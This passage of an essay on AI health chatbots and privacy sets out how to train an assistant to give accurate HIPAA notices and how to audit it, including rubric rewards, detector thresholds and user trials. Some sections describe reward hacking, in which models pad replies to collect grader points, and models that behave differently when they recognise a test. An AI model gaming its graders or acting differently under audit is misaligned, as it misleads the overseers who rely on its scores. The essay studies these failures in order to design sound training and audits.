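### Warnings or better defaults

One objection is that these notices make patients do work that the company or the law should do for them. Solove makes this objection to privacy self-management, and he is largely right. In the earlier illustration, a notice changed what 36 of every 1,000 people sent. If the company stopped training on health chats by default, it would protect everyone in that group except those who opted in, and nobody would have to read a notice.

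Short retention would help in the same way. Foushee's bill would let companies keep chats for up to five years, which is a generous limit. Deleting a chat after 30 days instead would cut the time during which it could leak by about 98%. Some people would lose records they value, such as a history of their symptoms over several months, but companies could let them save particular conversations.

The bill's other limits are stricter. A company would need an adult user's consent before training on their chats, could not sell the chats or use them to target advertising, and would have to delete them on request. Government bodies could demand them only with the kind of court order that wiretaps require. A husband's lawyer in a custody case might still be able to get them, because that restriction applies to government bodies.

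The bill's remedies also give the data rules more weight than the notices. Under the U.S. House text, an injured person could claim up to $10,000 for each violation of the data rules, but no more than $10,000 in total for violations of the rules on notices and misleading claims. In either case, she could claim her actual losses if they were higher.

These measures would help the woman more than a sentence about HIPAA would, and a company that can make only one change should start with its defaults. But a company can reverse its own defaults, as OpenAI did when it changed its health feature between January and November. Legislation is slow, and neither better defaults nor shorter retention would tell her that she was wrong about HIPAA. Healthcare Brew quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, as saying that many users may not know HIPAA doesn't cover these chatbots.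 The association wrote to Congress in April asking for more disclosure, along with stronger security and oversight.

The objection is most serious when a company treats a user who reads the notice and carries on as having agreed to whatever happens next. For training, Foushee's bill would require the company to ask for consent separately and in plain words, and to make refusing at least as easy as agreeing. The company could not infer consent from continued use or from acceptance of general terms. The woman could then read the notice and send her report without giving the company permission to train on it.

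## How to train an assistant to give the notice

Under the narrow policy, the model mentions privacy only when a user shows a false belief about it or shares identifying details that the answer doesn't need. That takes judgement, and no published work appears to have trained a model to give such a notice unprompted. The closest evidence comes from work on training models to answer medical questions, follow written rules, keep private details out of messages and refuse fewer harmless requests.

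### Writing the rule

The developer first needs a rule precise enough that two people would apply it in the same way. It might read:

> Answer the user's question first. Then add one or two sentences about privacy if the user has said or implied something false about who may see or use this chat, or if the user has shared, or is about to share, details that identify a real person and that the answer does not need. Leave these sentences out if anyone may be in immediate danger. In the second case, also leave the sentences out if the user has already had this notice. Take facts about the law and the company only from the system prompt. If the user asks about privacy, always answer truthfully.

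The words "a real person" exclude a character in a novel but include a mother whose medical report her daughter pastes in. They also include a nurse's patient, but the nurse needs a different message because HIPAA still binds her hospital and she may be breaking its rules.

Precision also helps with grading. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave consistently with written principles, using a jury of AI models with different ethical outlooks. It expects jurors to agree about a precise rule but not about a vague one, such as being "good and respectful". The model was trained on eight of ten categories of request, and its consistency also improved on the other two. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it replies. This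 method reduced unnecessary refusals. Both results give some hope that a model could apply the privacy rule to conversations unlike its training examples.

The second condition depends on a judgement that researchers have already trained models to make for another purpose. The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) taught small models which details to include when they write messages for a user. Someone booking a party, for example, needs to give her name and the number of guests, but not her medical history. The reward for each reply was the share of necessary details it included minus the share of inappropriate ones.

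After training on 590 synthetic examples, one model with 7 billion parameters left out everything inappropriate in 75% of test cases, up from 47%. It included everything necessary and nothing inappropriate in 48%, up from 30%. A little data can therefore improve a model, but this one still failed more than half the time. The training in the dissertation also concerned what an assistant tells other people, and did not cover commenting on what users tell the assistant.

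### Building matched conversations

The developer then writes pairs of conversations that differ only in the fact that determines whether the assistant should give the notice.

| What differs | Give the notice | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Whose report it is | The woman's own, with her name on it | The same report, written for a character in her novel |
| The product | "Good thing HIPAA covers this chat," in a consumer app | The same words in a hospital portal that HIPAA covers |
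| Urgency | She asks whether her antidepressant is safe in pregnancy and includes her patient number | The same message, but she adds that she has just taken the whole packet |
| Whether the task needs her name | She asks what the result means | She asks for a letter to her insurer about the result |
| Her belief | "A court could never see this" | "I know a court could see this" |

Without the right-hand column, a model could learn to give the notice whenever it sees the word "antidepressant". Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, showed that this happens easily with refusals. They trained a model on 256 harmful requests and added a stock refusal only to the replies to requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. Its answers about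 drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed, but it also became worse at questions about money.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to write such sets. It tested 41 language models on 19 mental health cases, each described from the viewpoints of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. Many of the models gave clinicians a consultation-style answer and everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. But the clinician wrote in clipped chart notes and the patient in misspelt, run-on sentences. Those differences are realistic enough for an audit, but in training they could teach a model to respond to the spelling. The woman and the novelist should therefore write in the same style.

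People should judge which versions are calm and which are urgent, because a model may be wrong about what counts as an emergency. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, two people sorted 227 real patient questions into three levels of urgency before the researchers graded four AI models' replies. A developer could have people sort its versions the same way and drop any pairs they disagree on.

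Most of the training data should be synthetic conversations, because training on people's real health chats would add to the problem the notice describes.

### Writing example replies

In supervised fine-tuning, people then write a good reply to each conversation, and the developer adjusts the model to make those replies more likely. For the novelist, the example reply explains the report without adding a notice. For the woman, it answers the question and might end with "Your name and patient number made no difference to this answer, so you can leave them out next time."

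It would be tempting to end every such reply with one sentence that the lawyers have approved, but Kim and Kim's results count against this. They tested a model on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. The training replies differed only in how they handled the harmful requests:

| Training replies to harmful requests | Harmless questions the model answered |
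|---|---|
| A stock refusal, then a reason | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% |
| A refusal in varied wording, then a reason | 55% |
| A reason only | 71% |
| A reason that names the specific request | 80% |

The second row is surprising because "Thank you for asking!" is not a refusal. The repetition itself seems to have made the model react to surface features of the question. The percentages won't carry over to privacy notices, because a notice isn't a refusal and these were small models. Still, example notices should probably vary in wording and refer to what the user shared. Lawyers can approve the facts without requiring identical wording.

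### Grading and reinforcing new replies

Example replies show the model what a good notice looks like, but it also needs practice in deciding when to give one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same conversation, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader is usually another AI model that marks each reply against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

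Health researchers already work this way. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on health conversations, most of them synthetic, and doctors wrote the marking criteria for each one. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 3,671 of its examples use a set of 34 criteria that several doctors validated, covering critical behaviour such as emergency referrals. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, uses real clinicians' chats, which are further from the woman's situation.

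These criteria can be used for training as well as testing. *RubricsTree* (2026) trained on the patient-facing conversations in the validated set because doctors agreed on what a good answer was. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) had an open model grade its own answers to HealthBench's easier questions, after which the model beat OpenAI's o3 on the hard ones. Developers may not need new criteria for every conversation, since *Health-SCORE* (2026) found that general, reusable criteria trained models about as well as criteria that people had written case by case. But experts should check the criteria, because *ClinAlign* (2026) found that rubrics edited by doctors gave better results than automatic drafts.

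All of this work is about the quality of medical advice, so it shows that rubric training can work but not that it can teach a privacy notice. It also relies on scores that can mislead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics by adding up the points for each criterion. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the criteria that doctors had agreed on, which were not used in training. The model had learned to collect easy points by mentioning things. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

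A privacy notice is that kind of easy point. Suppose a rubric gives four points for the right answer about the antidepressant and six for a timely, accurate, short and useful notice. A reply with a good notice and a wrong answer about the drug would then outscore a correct reply without the notice. Limiting the length would not solve this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained a version whose answers were 42% shorter, and that version scored only 27.1 on the doctors' criteria. Grouping the criteria, so that a reply earned points only by meeting a whole group, brought the score up to 36.8, which recovered less than two-fifths of the loss.

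For the notice, it seems safer to make the medical answer a condition of earning anything. Let *m* be 1 if the medical answer is right, complete and easy to find, and 0 otherwise. Let *d* be 1 if the model was right to give or omit the notice, and *c* be 1 if the reply contains no false or harmful statement about privacy. The reward is then:

*R* = *m*(*d* + *c*)/2

Suppose the woman writes "Good thing HIPAA covers this chat" and the model produces four replies. One answers her question and corrects her, and scores 1. Two answer it without correcting her, and score 0.5 each. The fourth corrects her perfectly but gives the wrong medical advice, and scores 0. A common method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, giving about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely. If all four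 had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from them, which is a reason to keep the half marks.

Nobody has tested this formula, and it depends on a competent grader. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked an inexpensive AI grader against three stronger ones. Early in training on medical tasks, the stronger graders unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the inexpensive grader had newly marked as met. By the end they rejected 65%, because the model had improved more at satisfying the grader than at answering. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

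The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting a reply that met only part of a multi-part criterion. Grouping criteria creates more multi-part criteria, but the developer can avoid the problem by having the grader mark each part separately and using ordinary software to combine the marks.

### Facts that belong in the system prompt

A model that learned in training that "HIPAA does not cover this chat" would be wrong whenever a hospital deployed it. What it had learned about state law or the company's terms could also be out of date within months. Training should therefore teach the model how to use the facts that the operator puts in the system prompt, such as:

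> This is a consumer app in the United States with no HIPAA agreement. Training on chats is on unless the user turns it off. The privacy notice has already been shown.

To make the model read these lines instead of relying on memory, the developer can vary them at random during training and include invented laws. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly gave models a random selection of 8 to 15 principles with each prompt and trained them to draft a reply, criticise it and revise it. When given medical principles they had never seen, the five trained models beat their untrained versions in 63% to 91% of comparisons, according to an AI judge.

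That supports putting changeable rules in the system prompt, but most of the training principles concerned manner, such as being friendly, so the study doesn't show that a model would handle a contract's terms accurately. The final replies were also long, averaging 568 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) compared with 238 for the untrained models, which is a drawback when the goal is to add a short sentence.

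Models can also come to depend too much on an instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test, the model's accuracy on those questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping such instructions in the system prompt.

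This dependence on product facts from the operator would be useful for legal claims, since a model without the facts should not make them. But if an operator forgot to mention privacy, the assistant could fail to correct a user who asks, "this stays between us, right?" Some training conversations should therefore include no product facts and show the model still correcting the user, but not naming a law.

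### How often the notice would be wrong

Even a good detector can produce more wrong notices than right ones when few conversations need a notice. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of a million conversations, or 50,000, need one. A detector that catches 90% of these gives 45,000 right notices. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950,000, it gives 47,500 wrong ones.

The developer can set a stricter threshold, at the cost of missing more people who need the notice:

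| Detector | Right notices | Wrong notices | Missed notices | Share of notices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 5,000 | 49% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1.5% | 40,000 | 14,250 | 10,000 | 74% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 35,000 | 4,750 | 15,000 | 88% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 25,000 | 950 | 25,000 | 96% |

Moving from the first row to the second avoids 33,250 wrong notices but misses 5,000 more people, so it is worthwhile if a missed notice is less than 6.65 times as bad as a wrong one. Moving from the second row to the third avoids another 9,500 wrong notices but misses another 5,000 people, so it is worthwhile only if a missed notice is less than 1.9 times as bad. The third row looks about right for a routine cholesterol result, but the first may be better for someone asking about abortion in a state that bans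 it.

The reward can set this threshold. If a missed notice reduces the reward *k* times as much as a wrong one, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the notice whenever the probability that one is needed exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, the threshold is 25%. The formula for *R* above penalizes both errors equally, so its threshold is 50%.

Half of the conversations in the matched pairs call for a notice. In a training set like that, a flag from the first detector would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 49% in the million conversations. A model trained only on matched pairs would probably warn people far too often, so the developer needs to mix in many ordinary conversations.

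Five per cent may also be too high. Zaman and Hoque found direct clinical identifiers in only about 0.35% of their donated conversations. If only those conversations called for a notice, the first detector would give about 3,200 correct notices and nearly 50,000 wrong ones. Counting names and false beliefs as well would raise the rate by an unknown amount. Counting any health detail would raise it much further, but judging by the conversations Wang and colleagues simulated, the assistant would then warn almost everyone in mental health chats.

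A separate detection step would make the threshold easier to adjust. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model list the sensitive claims in a message, record whether each is the user's own disclosure, and attach a confidence value. Recording whose disclosure it is could help with the novelist, and a developer could change the minimum confidence without retraining the model. The developer should also set a separate minimum for possible emergencies, where a wrong notice could do the most harm.

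### Notices in the wrong conversations, or none at all

A habit that a developer rewards in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and similar creatures. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that happened to favour metaphors about these creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions. Some of those replies probably helped to spread it further when OpenAI used model-written text to train later models. A privacy notice rewarded in medical conversations could spread in the same way to unrelated ones, such as requests for recipes.

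*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spread. Models trained to give flattering answers to legal or medical questions became about as flattering on subjects such as finance and sport. Dangerous advice spread less. Training only the last few layers of the model reduced that spread further but made little difference to flattery. Flattery is probably the closer comparison, because a needless caveat is also a matter of manner. However, the training data in the study contained only the unwanted behaviour. Including examples of recipes and tax questions with no notice should limit the spread, and the developer should remove stray notices from any model-written text it reuses.

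The notice could also disappear from later models. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025, though the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Later training that discourages caveats could remove a privacy notice too, so the developer would have to repeat the training for the notice, or at least check that it still appears, with each new model.

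### False reassurance and overconfident law

A grader that rewards a warm tone may also reward sentences such as "Leave out your name and this is completely anonymous." That is false if the woman is logged in, and it encourages her to share more. The rubric should fail any reply that promises anonymity or secrecy that the system prompt does not support. It should also fail any reply that offers to warn her if she shares anything sensitive, because at the second threshold in the table the model would miss one in five of the conversations that need a notice. If she saw no notice, she couldn't tell whether none was needed or the model had missed it.

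Legal claims can become too firm in much the same way. If most of the example notices state that HIPAA does not apply, the model may repeat this in a hospital portal where the operator left the HIPAA line of the system prompt blank. Some training conversations should therefore omit that line, and the grader should fail any reply to them that states unconditionally whether HIPAA applies. But if the grader penalised firm claims everywhere, the model would learn to write that "privacy protections may vary", which is too vague to help the woman. When the system prompt states that there is no HIPAA agreement, the reply should state plainly that HIPAA does not cover the chat.

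## How to audit whether the notices are right and do good

An assistant could follow a good rule badly. It could also follow its rule perfectly and still leave people worse off, because correct notices might stop them from asking questions. Auditors need a separate study for each problem. They can use invented users to check whether the assistant gives true notices in the right conversations, but they need real users to find out whether the notices help.

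### A test that an outsider could run

Before testing anything, the auditor writes short profiles of invented users and decides what the rule requires in each case. The profiles should vary in health problem, country, product and conversation length. One user might give her patient number in her first message and another in her fortieth, when the model may no longer be following its instructions. Six health problems, three countries, three products and three lengths make 162 combinations. Adding a matched version of each that should not get a notice, and running every version ten times, gives 3,240 conversations.

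A language model can play the users, as in Wang and colleagues' simulated chats. The simulated user has to reveal the patient number or the false belief at the planned point and otherwise not bring up privacy. If the simulated user asks whether HIPAA applies, the test measures whether the assistant can answer a direct question, which is much easier than noticing that someone has misunderstood.

The auditor needs to run each message repeatedly because a model can answer it differently each time. Ten runs are too few to find rare mistakes. Even an assistant that makes a false legal claim 26% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of making none in ten runs. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean runs. That many are worth doing for a message about an overdose, but not for one about a cholesterol result.

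The auditor should then report four results separately:

- **Missed notices:** the share of conversations needing a notice in which the assistant gave none.
- **Over-warning:** the share of the other conversations in which it gave one anyway.
- **Legal accuracy:** the share of its statements about privacy that were true for that product and place.
- **Medical quality:** how good the rest of the reply was, according to graders who could not see the privacy sentences, compared with replies from the same model without the rule.

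A single overall score would hide the trade-off between the first two. The table shows the share of conversations that three invented assistants each get right when 10% of the test conversations need a notice and when half do.

| Assistant | Missed notices | Over-warning | Right when 10% need a notice | Right when 50% need a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Warns selectively | 20% | 10% | 89% | 85% |
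| Always warns | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |

The assistant that never warns anyone gets the best score with the first mix. So a company could improve its score by changing the mix of test conversations without changing the assistant.

### What happened to medical disclaimers

No published audit appears to have tracked a privacy notice in this way. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) used an automated pipeline to check custom medical versions of ChatGPT and found that 57% of those with external actions lacked adequate privacy disclosures. But a single count cannot show whether disclosures are becoming more or less common.

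The best worked example of an audit looks for a different message, the disclaimer that an AI is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou tested 17 language models released since 2022. Between February and April 2025, they asked each model 500 medical questions that people commonly search for, repeating each question three times. The set had 100 questions each on symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They searched the replies for phrases such as "I am an AI" and also reviewed them by hand. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

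By release year, the models' average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. Even the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave disclaimers in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety, so the woman with the lab report would hardly ever have seen one.

The downward trend is probably real, but the yearly figures are less reliable than they appear. The researchers tested every model in 2025, so the first figure does not show what ChatGPT's users saw in 2022. The averages also depend on which models fall in each year. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 figure is a simple average of that year's nine models, as the 2023 and 2025 figures seem to be, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for more than six of the 7.5 percentage points, and the other eight models averaged about 1.3%. Comparisons within a company are more convincing.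 OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. The average across all four models is about 10%.

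Later studies don't contradict the decline, because they differ in what they counted. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 97% of 908 replies told the user to consult a professional, advice that Sharma and colleagues excluded from their count. Flathers and colleagues counted this advice and disclaimers separately in 35,055 replies about mental health, and found that 85% recommended a professional and 11% included a disclaimer.

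The disclaimer rate depends as much on the choice of questions as on the definition. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' mental health questions, but in Flathers and colleagues' cases its rate was 4% for clinicians, 24% for caregivers and 12% for patients. On images, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's replies about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1–2% on chest X-rays for OpenAI's late-2024 models. The rate can also vary by task within one study. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, the disclaimer rate for questions about back pain fell from 82.8% on text to 28% on tasks with images.

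Anyone tracking privacy notices should reuse the same conversations each time and keep every reply, so that a later auditor can recount the notices under a different definition. The first auditor also has to decide at the start whether "I don't need your name" counts as a notice or only a sentence about the law does.

### Graders that disagree and models that change

People can disagree about whether a reply contains even a simple message. Flathers and colleagues had pairs of people code the same 200 replies. They agreed 93% of the time on whether the model had said it was not a doctor, but only 77% of the time on whether it had recommended a professional. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.79 for the first question and 0.39 for the second. The AI grader found the recommendation in 85% of replies, while the people found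 it in 74%. An auditor who switched from human graders to the AI grader between audits could see the rate rise by 11 points even if the assistant had not changed.

The auditor can reduce this problem by asking narrower questions. Graders will probably agree more often on "Does the reply say that HIPAA does not cover the chat?" than on "Does the reply warn the user about privacy?" Two people should also grade a random sample at every audit, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed with each other and with the AI grader. When the AI grader changes, the new one should regrade the old replies too.

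A change of model can matter more than any of this. In Flathers and colleagues' test, Qwen 3.5 Plus gave the not-a-doctor disclaimer to 91% of patients, Qwen 3.7 Plus to 51% and Qwen 3.8 Max to 4%, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Outsiders also can't always tell when the version has changed, because only five of the 41 models came with a dated snapshot and developers could update some of the others without notice. The auditor should rerun the test every month or so, and keep some of the test conversations secret so that developers can't train on them.

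### Automated auditors

Software can now run much of this test. Anthropic released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025. The user gives Petri's auditor model a short instruction, such as to play a pregnant woman who assumes HIPAA covers the chat. The auditor writes her messages and creates any documents she uploads, and a separate judge model scores the conversation. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit.

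Petri was originally built to find bad behaviour rather than to measure how common it is. Its auditor can normally roll a conversation back and try another approach. If it keeps trying until the assistant makes a false claim about HIPAA, the result shows that the mistake is possible but not how often the woman would encounter it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a modified version without rollbacks, limited to 30 auditor turns, which would suit this test better. Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for assessing a single behaviour in more depth.

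The auditor's instructions can affect the result, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns in its subtitle. An auditor model that has read about privacy failures might write a more leading conversation. Anyone comparing two assistants should give the auditor the same material for both and publish it.

The same paper describes a growing concern that models recognise tests and behave differently in them. An assistant might then give careful notices to auditors and omit them for everyone else. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to make scenarios more realistic, and a later add-on called Dish can run the test with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. Outsiders seldom have access to those, but they can test through ordinary consumer accounts, which include whatever instructions and banners the company uses. The patients they invent should also make typing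 errors and reveal facts gradually.

The most direct check, which only the company can make, is to compare how often the assistant gives the notice in tests and in similar real conversations. If the rate is 90% in tests but 60% in real conversations, the test is a poor guide to ordinary use, whether or not the model detected that it was being tested.

### A trial with real users

Even a perfect score in these tests would not show that the notice does any good. To find that out, researchers need to give the notice to some people and not to others. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tested medical disclaimers in a similar way. They gave participants medical problems to put to assistants, randomly added a disclaimer to the replies, and asked them what they would do next. A field trial of the notice would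 use people's own problems and record what they actually did.

The experiment would have three groups. One would see no notice, one would see a plain sentence about HIPAA, and one would see that sentence with a button that removes names and record numbers. The button-only group suggested earlier is worth adding if the company has enough users.

The software should assign people to a group with a notice or a group without one when they are first about to send health information. In the group without a notice, it should record that moment and show nothing. If researchers instead compared people who saw a notice with all other users, they would be comparing people who had health questions with many who had none. The software should assign each person once, rather than each chat separately, because someone who reads the notice in one chat may remember it in the next.

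Four outcomes matter:

- **Understanding.** A week later, researchers ask a random sample whether federal health privacy law limits what the company can do with their chats, and whether any law does. The second question catches people who now wrongly think that no law protects them.
- **Identifying details.** Software counts names and record numbers separately from medical facts.
- **Abandoned questions.** These are cases in which the person sends no health message within 24 hours. A shorter limit would include people who only paused to think.
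- **Later care.** After a month, researchers ask whether people got an answer elsewhere, spoke to a clinician, or stopped a medicine without advice.

Abandonment determines how large the trial must be. Suppose 10% of people abandon their question without a notice, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 11%. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of people needed in each group is:

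*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / (0.11 − 0.10)² ≈ 14,700

The 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Three groups would need about 44,000 people in total. If researchers compare both notices with the group that gets no notice, a common correction halves the significance level for each comparison, which raises the required size to about 17,900 people per group.

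Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. In the invented cholesterol example earlier, the notice did more harm than good if it deterred over 12 people in 10,000. Detecting a rise that small, from 10% to 10.12%, would take nearly a million people in each group. So a trial with 14,700 people per group that found no significant rise would not show that the notice is safe. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a rise they would accept and report whether the results rule out anything larger.

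Whether people later get care is harder to measure because it relies on a survey. If 30% of people reply, researchers need to enrol about 49,000 people per group to get 14,700 replies. A larger sample doesn't fix the bias if the people who gave up on getting care are the ones who ignore the survey.

### Consent, crises and unsent drafts

Researchers normally tell people what a study is about before they join, but people who know that a trial concerns privacy may share less in every group. The researchers could instead invite users to join a study of how the app handles health questions and explain the rest afterwards. US research rules let an ethics board approve incomplete explanations for some studies with minimal risk. Minimal risk may be hard to argue here, because one outcome is whether people give up on getting care. The company could instead show the notice to every user without asking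 an ethics board, but it would then learn much less about the harm.

Another problem is that researchers would knowingly leave some people in the group without a notice with a false belief. In every group, the assistant should still answer truthfully when someone asks about privacy and correct anyone who states the false belief. This is worth doing even though it makes the groups slightly more alike. Everyone should see the notice when the trial ends.

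The trial should exclude people in crisis. The software will miss some of them, so an independent monitor should be able to stop the trial if distressed users start leaving. But the monitor could easily miss a small effect. Under the earlier estimate, the notice is acceptable for suicidal users only if it deters no more than four in 10,000, so this trial cannot justify showing it to them.

Studying private health chats in order to protect privacy is also odd, and abandoned questions are the worst case. To count them, the company has to record that someone typed a health question and decided not to send it. Researchers should not collect the message itself, because she chose to keep it from the company. Her phone should report only that she reached the point where a notice could appear, and whether she sent a health message afterwards. Even that record suggests that she had a health question,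 so the company should separate it from her account, add it to the total for her group and delete it.

Outside researchers would then receive only totals, not transcripts, so they could not check whether the software had counted names correctly. To check that, they could ask a few hundred volunteers to donate conversations.

### Who could do this, and what California requires

A university could run the first study alone, given access to the model, some consumer accounts and people to check the grading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses an earlier draft of a California bill, points out that testing is hard when testers can access only customer-facing outputs. That matters less here than for most AI risks, because customers see the notices. The university would still need the company's help to learn the system prompt, the dates of updates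 and how often real conversations call for a notice.

A university could also measure understanding. If a notice cut the share of people who think HIPAA applies from 37% to 20%, a trial with about 107 people in each group would be enough to detect the change. Only a company with a widely used assistant could easily measure abandonment. The company should let outside researchers write the plan, publish it before the trial starts, analyse the totals and publish the results whatever they are. Otherwise, a company that dislikes the notice could choose the definition of abandonment that makes the notice look worst.

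Auditors can find it hard to stay independent when the company they are auditing also supplies their access. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents. A few thousand health chats should cost far less, so a university could pay for them itself.

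California passed two laws on AI audits in September 2026, but neither would require a company to do any of this. The first requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit. Connecticut and Virginia also have laws on independent verification, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

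The second law regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" must register with the state from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. No state law appears to require a notice about HIPAA, so an audit of the notice would probably not be covered, though an audit of whether a health chatbot meets California's new confidentiality duty might be. The auditor must give the company a report that describes any important gaps in the auditor's access, which would be a good rule for voluntary audits too. The law does not require anyone to publish the report.

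California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe it as the only US law with that requirement. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, according to CalMatters. These audits check whether operators comply with the child safety law, so they would not show whether an adult who pastes a lab report into a general assistant gets an accurate notice. A legislature could extend the audit requirement to health disclosures, but it would first have to decide what the assistant must tell users.
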